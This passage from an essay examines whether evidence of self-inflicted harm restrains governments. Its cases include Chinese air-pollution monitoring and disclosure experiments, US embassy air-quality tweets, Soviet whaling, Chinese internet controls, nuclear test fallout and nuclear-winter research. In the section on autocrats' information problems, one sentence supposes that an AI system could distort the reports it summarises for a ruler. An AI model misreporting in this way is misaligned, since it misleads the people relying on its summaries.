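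But substitution can't explain every such case. *Death Dust* (Potter, Bidgood and colleagues, 2023), a book that expands on the article, adds other countries to the comparison. A Lowy Institute review of the book lists Britain, Egypt and Iraq among the states that pursued radiological weapons and eventually gave them up. Egypt and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to use instead. Iraq tested radiological bombs in 1987 and dropped the project because they spread too little radiation to be useful.

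Potter and colleagues consider whether events such as the war in Ukraine could encourage states to take up radiological weapons again. Bidgood also points to Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo that many analysts think may carry a warhead encased in cobalt to increase its fallout. That would not strictly be a radiological weapon, since it relies on a nuclear explosion, but it would be meant to cause the same contamination. If governments abandoned the earlier weapons because they worked badly, better technology could revive their interest even if their knowledge of the harm stayed the same.

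## How autocratic governments respond to evidence of harm at home

The Soviet government knew that its germ warfare work had killed its own citizens at Sverdlovsk, but it hid the cause and continued the work. This one case doesn't show how autocracies, states whose rulers cannot lose power in free elections, usually respond to such evidence. Autocrats have reason to want accurate reports about dirty air or failing harvests, because these problems can damage the economy or set off protests, but they often have trouble getting such reports.

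Officials who depend on a ruler for promotion have reason to hide bad news. In 1958 Chinese officials competed to report record harvests. The state took its share of the grain based on the inflated figures, leaving many villages with too little to eat, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in a letter to Mao Zedong in 1959, Mao dismissed him, which gave other officials more reason to keep quiet.

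A hypothetical example shows how punishing bad news makes the problem worse. Suppose a mayor has missed a pollution target but can claim to have met it. He gains 10 points if his superiors believe him and loses 30 if they find out. If he loses nothing by reporting honestly, lying is the better choice for him as long as the chance of discovery is below 25%. If the ruler punishes mayors who miss their targets, so that the mayor loses 20 points by reporting honestly, lying is better until the chance of discovery reaches 75%. A ruler who punishes failure harshly therefore needs much better ways of checking officials' reports.

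Journalists, courts and opposition parties can check official reports, but an autocrat usually restricts them because they could also help his opponents. He can send inspectors, but they are also subordinates with careers to protect. He can avoid that problem by relying on instruments, although an AI system could still distort the reports it summarised for him.

### Automatic monitors

China's central government rewards local officials who reach economic and social targets, for example by promoting them. Suspecting that some were tampering with pollution readings, it installed automatic monitors that published their readings in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares each city's figures just before and just after it switched to the new system, which cities did on different days. Reported levels of PM10, airborne particles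 up to 10 micrometres across, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. Satellites detected no change in the air, so the earlier reports had shown only about three-quarters of the pollution.

The American Economic Association, which published the study, notes that the estimated change was positive in more than 70% of the cities. This suggests that manipulation was widespread and not the work of a few dishonest officials. Greenstone and colleagues also found that heavily polluted cities were more likely to under-report and richer cities less likely. Because of these differences, Beijing could not have corrected the figures by scaling them all up by the same proportion.

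The false figures had also misled residents. After the switch, online searches for face masks tripled and searches for air filters rose by 20%, which suggests that people had not been doing enough to protect themselves.

The monitors supplied the first of the six links in the chain described earlier, a measurement of the harm. China's government installed them as part of a campaign against pollution, to find out whether local officials were telling it the truth, so they don't show that evidence persuaded the country's leaders to care about smog.

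### Public ratings in Chinese cities

Ordinary comparisons cannot easily show whether openness reduces pollution, because governments that perform well have more reason to publish their records. *Transparency by Chinese cities reduces pollution violations and improves air quality* (Liu, Buntaine and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that avoided this problem by randomly choosing which cities came under pressure to publish.

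National rules already required Chinese city governments to disclose information on factory emissions, inspections, public complaints and the environmental effects of new projects, but many published only some of it. The Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs, a Chinese non-governmental organisation, had been rating cities on their compliance since 2008. For the experiment, the researchers chose 50 cities that nobody had rated before and paired those with similar levels of disclosure. From 2015, one city in each pair, chosen at random, received a public rating. The researchers scored the other 25 without telling them or anyone else.

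The rated cities appeared in an annual report that television and newspapers covered, and the researchers delivered copies to the local environment bureaus. A city earned its score by publishing the required information, even if it made the city look bad. In the first year, the ratings raised disclosure by about 7 points on a 100-point scale.

That modest change had large effects on pollution. The study followed the cities until 2020. In the rated cities, major polluters with automatic monitors on their smokestacks broke emission limits 37% less often than those in the unrated cities. The rated cities carried out about 90% more inspections, and their air pollution fell by 8–10% relative to the unrated cities. PM2.5, particles small enough to pass from the lungs into the blood, fell by 3.7 micrograms per cubic metre. The researchers estimate that cleaner air prevented 2,008 deaths a year in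 the 25 rated cities.

Liu and colleagues call the 37% estimate "noisy", so the true effect could be considerably larger or smaller. The inspection records start in 2017, after the ratings began, so the researchers couldn't check whether the two groups of cities had inspected equally often beforehand. They registered their design in advance but had not anticipated most of the outcomes they later measured. The finding on air quality is stronger because satellite data confirmed it, so the rated cities can't have produced it by tampering with their monitors.

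Most of the improvement came from the firms with the worst records. Firms that don't sell to consumers also improved, although they have less to fear from bad publicity, and people in the rated cities didn't search online for pollution more often than before. Liu and colleagues therefore think that local governments regulated more strictly after publishing more information, perhaps because they expected complaints from residents or pressure from Beijing.

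Liu and colleagues limit their conclusion to places where both the public and higher levels of government want to hold local governments to account, as they did in China. They cite another analysis, which suggests that the ratings reduce pollution only when officials' careers also depend on meeting pollution targets. Two of the same researchers contributed to an earlier study that found no effect on pollution and described the ratings as transparency without accountability.

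Fear of unrest can make officials accountable even without elections. *Empowering Environmental Governance with Satellite Data* (2025) describes another Chinese experiment, which compared private appeals to regulators with public complaints on social media about firms that broke pollution rules. The public complaints reduced those firms' violations by 60%. The experimenters concluded that public complaints made regulators worry less about economic growth and more about avoiding unrest, which would mean that officials responded more to how many people knew about the pollution than to the evidence itself.

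Both experiments show that information can help an autocracy control its own officials and companies. They did not test whether evidence can change a ruler's mind, because China's central government had already set emissions limits and ordered cities to disclose their records. The experiments made local governments more likely to carry out those policies.

### The American embassy's monitors

A better test of whether evidence can influence a national government began in 2008, when the US embassy in Beijing installed a PM2.5 monitor on its grounds. The embassy was worried about the health of its staff and their families, according to *Air Pollution in Major Chinese Cities* (Lowsen and Conway, 2016). It posted the readings on Twitter every hour, at a time when Beijing's official air quality index did not include PM2.5. US consulates in four other Chinese cities later did the same.

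China's government first tried to stop the embassy from publishing its air-quality readings. Chinese diplomats complained in 2009 that the readings confused the public, and in June 2012 a deputy environment minister, Wu Xiaoqing, told foreign embassies to stop. He argued that publishing the data broke the international convention on diplomatic relations, and that only the Chinese government had the right to release it.

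By then, however, the government was already changing its policy, having adopted its first national standard for PM2.5 earlier in 2012. *Air quality indicators* (Achanta and Aung, 2025) credits the embassy's tweets with leading China to propose new standards, although Chinese campaigners had also taken up the cause. In January 2013 severe smog covered much of north-eastern China for about two weeks. Lowsen and Conway report that official efforts increased markedly afterwards, with more monitoring and a system of public warnings. The same year China launched what *From Fog to Smog* (Barwick, Li and colleagues, 2019) calls a "landmark program" to monitor air quality and publish the results in real time.

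The Chinese government, which had tried to suppress the US embassy's air quality readings, was now publishing its own. The embassy probably deserves some of the credit, but residents could see and smell the smog for themselves, so it is hard to separate the effect of the readings from that of the pollution. The smog also made the readings harder to dismiss, because anyone in Beijing could compare them with the view from the window. Russian officials could reject American claims about satellite debris more easily, because few Russians could check them.

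Cleaner air took much longer. The embassy measured average PM2.5 in Beijing at 85 micrograms per cubic metre in 2008, 104 in 2010, 102 in 2013 and 83 in 2015. After seven years of tweets, the air was about as dirty as when they began, and in 2015 only 28.5% of days met China's standard. Beijing's air improved much more in later years, but so much else had changed by then that this is weak evidence that the tweets helped.

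The State Department extended the programme to other countries, so Jha and La Nauze (2022) could look for an average effect in *US Embassy air-quality tweets led to global health benefits*. They used data from 1998 to 2019 on 466 cities in 136 countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. By 2020, 50 of these cities, in 36 countries, had an embassy monitor. Satellite data provided pollution estimates even for years when nobody was measuring it on the ground. Jha and La Nauze estimated the monitors' effect by comparing cities based on whether and when they received one.

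Jha and La Nauze found that the monitors reduced PM2.5 by 2 to 4 micrograms per cubic metre. They valued the resulting fall in early deaths at $127 million for the median city in 2019. They also found that American diplomats' hardship pay fell as the air improved, and that residents searched online for air quality more often after the tweets began.

The State Department didn't choose the cities at random. If it tended to install monitors where pollution was already becoming a political issue, some of the improvement would have happened without them. Some of the cities are also in democracies such as India, so the average effect doesn't show how autocracies respond.

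It is also unclear why the monitors worked. La Nauze told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the American government may have put implicit pressure on local authorities, residents may have campaigned for cleaner air, or individuals may have changed their behaviour. Residents may also have trusted the readings because the United States had no reason to manipulate them. The study therefore supports the claim that credible information reduces pollution, but it doesn't show that a government changed its policy because it learned that it was harming itself.

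In March 2025 the State Department suspended public access to the data. A journal then withdrew its acceptance of Achanta and Aung's paper on five Indian cities because other researchers could no longer obtain the readings it used. *Rebuilding GeoHealth* reports that the monitoring itself also stopped. By then China had its own national network, but the University of Queensland (2022), where La Nauze worked, reported that the World Health Organization considered monitoring inadequate, particularly in less developed countries. After the suspension, governments that had relied on the embassies for evidence no longer had it.

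### Soviet whaling

Soviet whaling continued even though the officials responsible had accurate information about the damage. The Soviet Union belonged to the International Whaling Commission, which sets catch limits under a 1946 treaty. Over the following decades, its fleets killed about 180,000 more whales than it reported. In the Southern Hemisphere, they killed more than 48,000 humpbacks but reported fewer than 3,000. The scale of the deception became public only in the 1990s, when Russian scientists released the true records.

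The state plan gave each fleet a production target, and crews earned bonuses for exceeding it. A good season gave planners a reason to raise the next season's target. Output counted toward the target even if the country had little use for it, and crews often threw away large parts of the animals they killed.

Soviet whaling fleets were destroying the stocks they depended on. They killed about 25,000 humpbacks in two Antarctic seasons, from 1959 to 1961, and the populations that migrate past Australia and New Zealand collapsed. Biologists who sailed with the fleets recorded the real catches and warned their superiors. In one story that Soviet whale scientists later told, the fisheries minister was warned that their grandchildren would live in a world without whales, and he replied that the grandchildren couldn't remove him from his job.

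During the Chinese famine, false reports from below misled the central government. In the whaling industry, central officials kept the true figures secret and sent false ones abroad. The true figures reached people who could act on them, but those people gained from meeting each year's target and expected to lose little if the whales ran out after they had left office.

Even a Soviet government that cared about future catches might have continued. Other countries hunted the same whales, so Japanese or Norwegian ships might have caught any that Soviet crews spared. The Soviet Union therefore bore only part of the harm from its own catch, and it would not have saved the stock by stopping on its own.

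The illegal catches fell sharply after 1972, when the whaling countries began to put observers on one another's ships. Many stocks were also badly depleted by then, so there were fewer whales to catch. Still, Soviet biologists had been supplying accurate figures for years without changing the policy, so the observers probably helped mainly by making false reports harder to send.

### The costs of controlling the internet

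China's government blocks foreign websites mainly to keep out political ideas and prevent protest. Sun (2024) points out in *Damocles's Switchboard* that the blocks also stop other kinds of information. Chinese researchers lose access to knowledge from abroad, while Chinese technology companies gain customers and their data because people can't use foreign services.

To measure these effects, Sun used tests by GreatFire, a group that checks whether websites can be reached from servers inside China. In June 2014, around the 25th anniversary of the killing of protesters near Tiananmen Square, the government blocked almost all of the 100 popular websites in Sun's sample. Apart from a brief relaxation, the tighter controls lasted until mid-2016.

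Sun matched Chinese firms that rely heavily on data, such as search engines, with other Chinese firms of similar size, debt and revenue. Two to three years after the new controls began, the data-intensive firms had gained about 26% in revenue relative to the others. When the government briefly unblocked many sites for the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the data-intensive firms had lost revenue relative to the others.

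Sun measured the quality of research articles by how often other researchers cited them. Among nearly a million Chinese articles, quality fell by about 10% in fields that depend heavily on reading earlier work, compared with fields that depend on it less. Compared with American articles, the quality of Chinese articles fell by 22% across all fields. The 10% figure is more reliable because it comes from comparing researchers who all worked in China. The 22% figure could have been affected by anything else that changed after 2014 for Chinese researchers but not for Americans, such as new rules on funding or promotion.

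Officials can't have acted on Sun's estimates, which appeared ten years after the controls. They did know that controls made technical work harder, since Chinese programmers had protested in 2013 when the government blocked GitHub, a site for sharing code. But the size of the loss was easy to miss, because Chinese research was catching up with American research overall and nobody could see how much faster it might have improved with an open internet.

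Political scientists use the term "dictator's dilemma" for the choice between letting in enough information to cause unrest and letting in too little for the economy to grow. Sun argues that the term exaggerates how much concern for innovation restrains autocrats, because the threat of protest is immediate, whereas weaker research harms the economy slowly. The researchers who suffer from restrictions on information are too scattered to organise easily, while the companies that benefit are fewer and richer.

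The exceptions to China's internet controls support this argument. New York University's Shanghai campus can generally reach sites that the government blocks elsewhere in the country. Foreign universities and donors have contracts with the state, and some can withhold money or teaching if it denies them access. Chinese researchers suffer from the same controls but have nothing comparable to withhold. The government therefore seems to respond more to people who can quickly harm its interests than to the total harm the controls cause.

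The state's later treatment of the technology companies suggests that the controls were not mainly meant to help them. People close to China's internet policymaking told Sun that the need for stability was the main reason for the crackdowns. Companies that had gained from the controls then tried to expand abroad, which threatened to put Chinese data within reach of foreign governments. The state responded with new data laws and, from 2020, a campaign against some of the largest companies.

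The government has reduced some of the harm to research. Since 2017 it has blocked fewer sites outright and used AI to find forbidden material more precisely, so more harmless material gets through.

### Why the responses differed

| | Where the harm fell | What restraint threatened | Who could check the facts | What the state did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City smog | On city residents, visibly and every day | Profits and some economic growth | Residents, Beijing and foreign embassies | Enforced limits more strictly |
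| Whaling | On future catches, including those of other countries | Production targets and bonuses | Soviet officials, until foreign observers came aboard | Carried on until stocks were badly depleted |
| Internet control | On scattered researchers, gradually | The rulers' control over dissent | Few people, and only years later | Kept the controls but made them more precise |

How much each government knew about the harm doesn't explain these differences. The Soviet fisheries ministry had better data on its whales than Beijing had on its air before automatic monitoring began.

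The effect on the rulers' own security better explains how autocratic governments respond. In China, smog could cause protests, so cleaning the air helped to protect the government, while opening the internet would have made protests easier to organise. Soviet whaling posed no such threat to the government, and Soviet citizens didn't know what was happening to the whales. Unlike people in a democracy, those who suffer under an autocracy can't try to vote the government out, so their suffering may influence policy only if it threatens something that the rulers already value.

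Governments' responses also depended on who had to make the sacrifice. China's leaders could order mayors and factory owners to cut pollution and punish those who refused. In the other cases, Soviet fisheries officials would have had to miss their own targets, and China's leaders would have had to accept a greater risk to their own power.

Outside checks were more useful when they exposed officials to someone who could punish them. The Chinese ratings went to a central government that wanted results, and the whaling observers reported to other countries, which could at least object to a violation. No comparable outsider could make China open its internet to Chinese researchers.

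These are only three cases from two countries, and democracies can behave in similar ways. Britain, for example, resisted cutting its sulphur emissions while the damage fell mainly on its neighbours. Still, the cases show that autocrats can act effectively on evidence of harm when it helps them to govern and when others bear most of the burden.

### From smog to weapons

Evidence about weapons rarely meets these conditions. Residents can see smog, and a foreign embassy can measure it from its own grounds. A weapons laboratory is usually secret, and the people who know most about its dangers depend on the programme for their jobs. An official who reports a serious accident may lose his position, as the mayor in the example might, but if he hides the accident, the ruler has fewer independent ways of finding out. Smog can also be measured every hour, which shows whether a policy is working.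 Serious weapons accidents are rare, so a programme can go for years without one and still be dangerous.

Another difference is that Chinese cities answer to Beijing, while states have no authority above them. Public ratings improved compliance because a higher government could punish a city that fell short. If a rating shows a government that it is endangering itself with a weapon, no higher authority can punish it, and its rivals may welcome the danger.

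Competition between cities also differs from competition between states. If one Chinese city closes a dirty factory and another opens one, the first may lose jobs, but the country keeps the production. Some studies that Liu and colleagues cite suggest that openness can reduce pollution partly at the expense of neighbouring cities. A state that gives up a weapon its rival keeps may be less able to defend itself, so the harm from its own use would have to be much greater before it stopped.

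The army and security services also help keep an autocrat in power, so taking away a weapon they value may be riskier for him than closing a factory. Evidence that the weapon endangers civilians may not persuade him to take that risk, especially if the government can keep the evidence secret.

An autocrat will probably pay more attention to evidence that he could lose control of a weapon, or that someone could turn it against him. In the early years of the Soviet nuclear arsenal, leaders kept warheads apart from the military units that would have fired them and had other forces guard them. They accepted a slower response in a crisis to reduce the risk that their own officers would use the weapons without permission. No treaty required this, and neither the public nor a foreign government had to press for it. But the leaders were protecting their own control of the weapons, and they kept building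 more.

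## Nuclear fallout and nuclear winter: measured harm against predicted harm

Nuclear weapons can harm their owner even if nobody uses them in war. In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested them in the open air, and the fallout reached their own people's food, where scientists could measure it. Nuclear winter, the cold and famine that might follow a nuclear war, has only been predicted, using computer models. If stronger evidence produces more restraint, fallout should have changed government behavior more than nuclear winter has.

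### Strontium in children's teeth

Splitting a uranium or plutonium nucleus can produce strontium-90, a radioactive substance that loses half its activity in about 29 years. A large explosion lifts it high into the atmosphere, and rain brings it down over the following months and years. Cows eat contaminated grass, and people drink the milk. Because strontium behaves chemically like calcium, the body builds some of it into bone, where its radiation can cause cancer. Children take up the most because their bones are growing.

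In 1953 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which made the country's nuclear weapons, and the air force's Project Rand began a secret programme called Project Sunshine, which measured strontium-90 in the bones of dead people around the world, especially the young. The programme became public in 1956, and the commission kept testing nuclear weapons throughout.

In December 1958, a group of scientists and residents in St. Louis, Missouri, began collecting baby teeth. A baby tooth forms before birth and in infancy and changes little afterwards, so the researchers could measure the strontium-90 in a tooth lost at age seven and estimate how contaminated the mother's and baby's food had been years earlier. Parents sent in roughly 300,000 teeth over 12 years. Louise Reiss, the physician who first ran the survey, published early results in the journal *Science* in November 1961, showing that strontium-90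 had risen steadily in children born during the 1950s.

The survey's best-known finding is that children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950. This finding came too late to have helped persuade President John F. Kennedy to accept the Partial Test Ban Treaty, though people often say it did. The treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, dates from August 1963, and children born that year didn't start losing their teeth until about 1969. Kennedy could only have known about the earlier, smaller rise. He did use the health argument in public, telling Americans that the number of children with cancer might seem statistically small but that even one death mattered.

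The tooth studies also measured contamination, not disease. The National Academy of Sciences considered 100 picocuries of strontium-90 per gram of calcium safe, and estimates for the average American were only three or four. To estimate deaths from those figures, scientists had to assume that very small doses do harm in proportion to their size, which they couldn't check. So the number of deaths from fallout was also a prediction, although scientists could measure every step leading up to it.

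Much of the contamination fell on countries other than those that carried out the tests. *Plutonium from Above-Ground Nuclear Tests in Milk Teeth* describes an official Swiss programme that has measured strontium-90 in the teeth of children born since 1950. Switzerland has never tested a nuclear weapon, so it could not reduce the harm it documented by stopping tests of its own.

### Sakharov and the testing pause

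Andrei Sakharov, one of the main designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, calculated in a Soviet scientific journal in 1958 that each megaton (the equivalent of a million tons of TNT) exploded in the atmosphere would eventually harm or kill about 10,000 people. Most would be victims of radioactive carbon, which forms when neutrons from the explosion hit nitrogen in the air and lasts for thousands of years. Sakharov assumed that even the smallest dose does some harm, so tiny doses to billions of people would add up to many victims.

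The Soviet authorities had a reason to let him publish. American officials were promoting a "clean" hydrogen bomb with little fallout, and his calculation showed that a clean bomb would still produce radioactive carbon.

However, most of the victims would be foreigners or people not yet born. The Soviet Union had about 7% of the world's population, so if the deaths were spread evenly, about 700 of every 10,000 would be Soviet. Sakharov thought it was wrong to kill any of them. But a government that counted only harm to its own country could accept 700 deaths over thousands of years for a weapon it considered vital. In terms of the worked example, Sakharov had shown that the total damage was large, but not that h was large.

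In March 1958, just after completing a series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and invited the United States and Britain to do the same. Both kept testing through the summer. In August President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a treaty were due to begin in Geneva. That autumn Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet nuclear programme, took Sakharov's case against further tests to Khrushchev, who rejected it. The Soviet Union tested again from the end of September until early November. After that, none of the three countries tested for almost three years, although they had signed no agreement.

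Fear of fallout helped bring about the pause in testing. It had grown since 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. But the pause was also easy to accept, because all three countries had just finished large series of tests and needed time to study the results.

At the end of 1959 Eisenhower said that the United States no longer considered itself bound by the testing pause, though it would give notice before testing. France, which had never joined the pause, exploded its first nuclear weapon in February 1960. In July 1961 Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that he would resume testing. Sakharov passed him a note arguing that new tests would help the United States more than the Soviet Union and would endanger the Geneva talks. He may have thought an argument about Soviet advantage was more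 likely to persuade Khrushchev than one about cancer. Khrushchev told him in front of the others to leave politics to the politicians.

The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September, during a crisis over Berlin, and set off more than 50 explosions in about two months. The largest, in October, was a 50-megaton bomb that Sakharov had helped design. By his earlier estimate, a bomb of that size would eventually claim hundreds of thousands of victims. The United States resumed testing underground within weeks and in the atmosphere the next spring.

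The expected benefit of testing rose between 1958 and 1961 because relations worsened and both countries had new designs to try. Nothing learned in those years made fallout seem safer. The evidence of harm was strong enough to sustain a pause only while testing offered little benefit.

The 1963 treaty let the three governments avoid most of the fallout and keep testing underground. The United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after the treaty. As with spray cans, governments acted on the evidence when they had a substitute.

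### Why France and China stopped

France and China refused to join the 1963 treaty, which they saw as an attempt by the established nuclear powers to preserve their lead. France tested in the atmosphere until September 1974 and China until October 1980. No treaty required either to stop, so their decisions are a better test of whether evidence of harm can restrain a state.

The French government always said that its Pacific tests were harmless. Its own staff knew that the first, in July 1966, had contaminated the inhabited Gambier Islands, but the government kept the measurements secret for decades. The islanders lived far from Paris and had little influence there. Evidence of danger to more powerful people had not stopped French tests either. In 1962 an underground explosion in Algeria burst out of the mountain and sent a radioactive cloud over the observers, including two government ministers,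 but France continued testing at the site until 1966.

Foreign pressure was much harder to hide. In 1973 Peru broke off diplomatic relations, New Zealand sent a frigate carrying a cabinet minister towards the test site, and trade unions in Australia and New Zealand boycotted French goods. The two countries also took France to the International Court of Justice. In June 1973 the court ordered France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on their territory while the case was pending. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and continued testing that summer and the next.

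In June 1974 the office of the new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, announced that France would be able to move to underground testing after that summer's series. The wording suggests that the date depended on engineering. Engineers had to drill deep shafts into the volcanic rock beneath a coral atoll, and the first underground test there took place a year later. The government considered its atmospheric tests harmless, so it had no medical reason to pay for a more expensive underground programme. The protests probably gave it a political reason. In that case France was responding to the damage to its foreign relations, much as Germany withdrew the saw-edged bayonet because of how its enemies reacted.

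In December 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled that France's public statements about ending atmospheric nuclear tests were a legally binding promise, which France could not withdraw at will even though it had made it unilaterally. Australia and New Zealand had measured fallout on their own territory, and this evidence helped them bring the case. But the court never ruled on whether the tests were lawful, because it found that France's promise left nothing to decide.

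There is less evidence about why China stopped testing in the atmosphere. It first tested underground in 1969 but continued atmospheric tests as well until 1980, so the availability of underground testing can't by itself explain why it stopped them. No country took China to court, and foreign protest was milder than the campaign against France, even though fallout from a 1976 Chinese test reached milk in the eastern United States. The government published little about the health of people near its test site in Xinjiang, so we can't tell whether officials had evidence of harm, let alone whether they acted on it.

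China didn't announce that it had stopped atmospheric testing until March 1986. Three months earlier, students from Xinjiang had protested against the nuclear tests, among other grievances. The protest may have influenced the announcement, but the last atmospheric test had taken place five years before it. China more likely stopped because it had already proved its main warhead designs and its new leaders wanted trade and better relations with the West.

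France and China both kept testing underground until 1996. Neither would have been likely to stop atmospheric tests without that option, though foreign protest probably hastened France's move underground. The health evidence mattered mostly because it alarmed neighbouring countries.

### How an attacker could starve itself

*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, describes how a nuclear winter would develop. Nuclear explosions would set cities on fire, and the fires would produce soot. In a firestorm, winds rush in from all sides and the hot air rises fast enough to carry soot to great heights. Sunlight would then warm the dark particles and lift them further, into the stratosphere, where there is no rain to wash them out. The soot would spread around the world and block sunlight for years.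 Temperatures and rainfall would drop, and crops would fail.

The idea of nuclear winter became famous in 1983, when Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Carl Sagan and two colleagues modelled wars between the United States and the Soviet Union. Later studies used better climate models and included a smaller war in which India and Pakistan explode 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs.

| Study | War | Predicted effect |
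|---|---|---|
| 1983 | US–Soviet, 5,000 megatons | Land temperatures of about −20°C after a month |
| 2007 | US–Russian, 150 million tonnes of soot | Cooling of 7–8°C and 45% less rain and snow, for years |
| 2007 | India–Pakistan, 5 million tonnes of soot | Cooling of about 1.25°C and 10% less rain and snow, for years |
| 2018 (Los Alamos) | India–Pakistan, same number of bombs | Modest effects for a few years, no nuclear winter |

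Robock and Toon (2012) concluded in *Self-assured destruction* that a nuclear attack by the United States or Russia could be suicidal. The title plays on "mutual assured destruction", the idea that neither side will attack because the other would retaliate. Robock, a climate scientist, told Kurtulik, writing for Rutgers University, that if one country struck first and the other did nothing, the smoke would still stop agriculture and everyone would starve.

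If that is right, a nuclear attack is the clearest example of a self-defeating externality, because the attacker loses more than it gains whatever its rival does. Such an attack would be at the top of the scale in the worked example.

Robock and Toon cite predictions that even the smaller war would cut farm output in parts of the United States and China by about 20% for four years and 10% for a decade. *Responding to a nuclear attack*, a wiki article, reports that in simulations from 2022 between 4% and 85% of humanity starved, depending on the war, with 90–95% of the deaths in countries that took no part. Most of the harm is therefore an externality, but even a small fraction of several billion deaths could be a national catastrophe for the attacker.

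However, the argument concerns only the use of nuclear weapons. A government that fully accepted it might never launch a first strike but still keep its whole arsenal to threaten others. It might also avoid admitting that it accepted the argument. Scouras and colleagues point out that if the United States publicised the risk, its adversaries might conclude that it was too afraid of its own weapons to use them.

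### Soot and targets

The Los Alamos result started a dispute that scientists have not settled. The laboratory simulated the same war with the same climate model as an earlier study that had found cooling of up to 1.6°C. The results differed because the smoke did not rise as high in the Los Alamos simulation. How high smoke rises depends on how much there is to burn in a city and whether a firestorm develops. Robock, Toon and a colleague replied that the simulated fire was not typical of the fires a nuclear attack on a crowded South Asian city would cause. Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, then found a larger effect on the climate than Los Alamos had, but a shorter one than Robock's group had found.

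Nobody can test the predictions of nuclear winter by experiment. *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023) cites recent forest fires that sent smoke into the stratosphere, but these are only indirect evidence of what burning cities would do. Officials also have grounds to suspect both sides of bias, since Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons and Robock's group campaigns for their abolition.

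Targeting matters just as much, because a missile silo in open country has little around it to burn. A war fought against silos could produce much less soot than one fought against cities, so a government can respond to the evidence by changing its targets while keeping its weapons. Scouras and colleagues doubt that smaller arsenals would reduce risk proportionally, because states that target cities to deter an attack would probably give up those targets last.

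In 2021 the US Congress commissioned a new assessment covering nuclear wars from small regional exchanges to large ones, according to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*. The resulting report, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), did not settle the matter. The National Academies found the greatest uncertainty at the start of the causal chain, in the fires and their smoke, and at the end, in how ecosystems and societies would respond. They recommended a coordinated comparison of models. According to the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, they also wanted researchers to pay less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes.

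The United Nations has set up its own panel of 21 scientists, whose report is due in 2027. UN officials say the last comparable UN study dates from 1988. The panel had a session scheduled in Geneva for September 2026. Its deputy chair, a survivor of the atomic bombings, hopes to influence nuclear states "through the power of science", according to Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*.

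Those states have shown mixed interest. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024) records that 144 countries voted in committee to create the panel. France, Russia and Britain voted against, China voted in favour, and the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea abstained. A government could accept the science and still vote against the study because it expects campaigners to use the findings against its deterrent.

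### Forces or speeches

Robock and colleagues argue that nuclear winter helped end the arms race. In a newspaper interview in February 1985, President Ronald Reagan compared a nuclear war with the nineteenth-century volcanic eruption that had brought snow in July to many countries. Mikhail Gorbachev, who suspended Soviet nuclear tests later that year, said in 2000 that the models had been "a great stimulus to us". The number of warheads in the world peaked in 1986 and has since fallen by more than 80%.

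The leaders of both superpowers referred to the science themselves, which is better evidence of belief than most cases offer, but weaker evidence that the belief changed policy. Reagan had said in 1982, before anyone published on nuclear winter, that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. The American stockpile had been shrinking since 1967, so only the Soviet one began to shrink in 1986. Gorbachev was speaking many years later, and the Soviet economy could not afford the arms race. Some of the largest cuts came in 1991 and 1992, when Washington and Moscow made matching unilateral pledges to withdraw thousands of short-range weapons, without a treaty or inspections. But the Cold War was ending by then, and American officials feared that a collapsing Soviet Union would lose control of its warheads, which explains the timing better than nuclear winter does.

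Documents from the time suggest that officials fitted nuclear winter into policies they already had. In 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that the findings only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, and rejected the idea that the United States could relax its deterrent because nuclear winter would frighten Soviet leaders. It also complained that Soviet scientists were repeating American analysis for propaganda. Reagan used nuclear winter to justify his planned missile defences, while Soviet officials used it to attack American ideas of a limited nuclear war. A specialist on Soviet policy testified in 1984 that there was no public sign that nuclear winter had affected Soviet doctrine or civil defence.

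Rueter and Kalil's *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* describes the same pattern among American strategists. Hawks took the findings as an argument for new weapons and missile defence, while doves took them as an argument for arms control. Scouras and colleagues find no definitive evidence that nuclear winter significantly affected arms reductions.

India and Pakistan provide a more recent test. Most nuclear winter studies since 2007 have been about a war between them, and both would suffer from it. Scouras and colleagues found no observable interest in this research from either government, and both arsenals have grown.

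The research had a clearer effect on countries without nuclear weapons. Robock and others presented it at three conferences in 2013 and 2014. They say many diplomats learned there for the first time that a distant nuclear war could starve their own people. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it.

### Knowing where the limit is

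The response may have been weak partly because of uncertainty about how many warheads it would take to cause nuclear winter. Sagan thought a war could not cause one below a certain threshold, which he put somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads. The games in which groups buy chips to prevent a disaster suggest that such a wide range matters.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, ran the experiments with 500 students in Germany. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Players first announced how many chips they planned to buy, but they didn't have to stick to that number.

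| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

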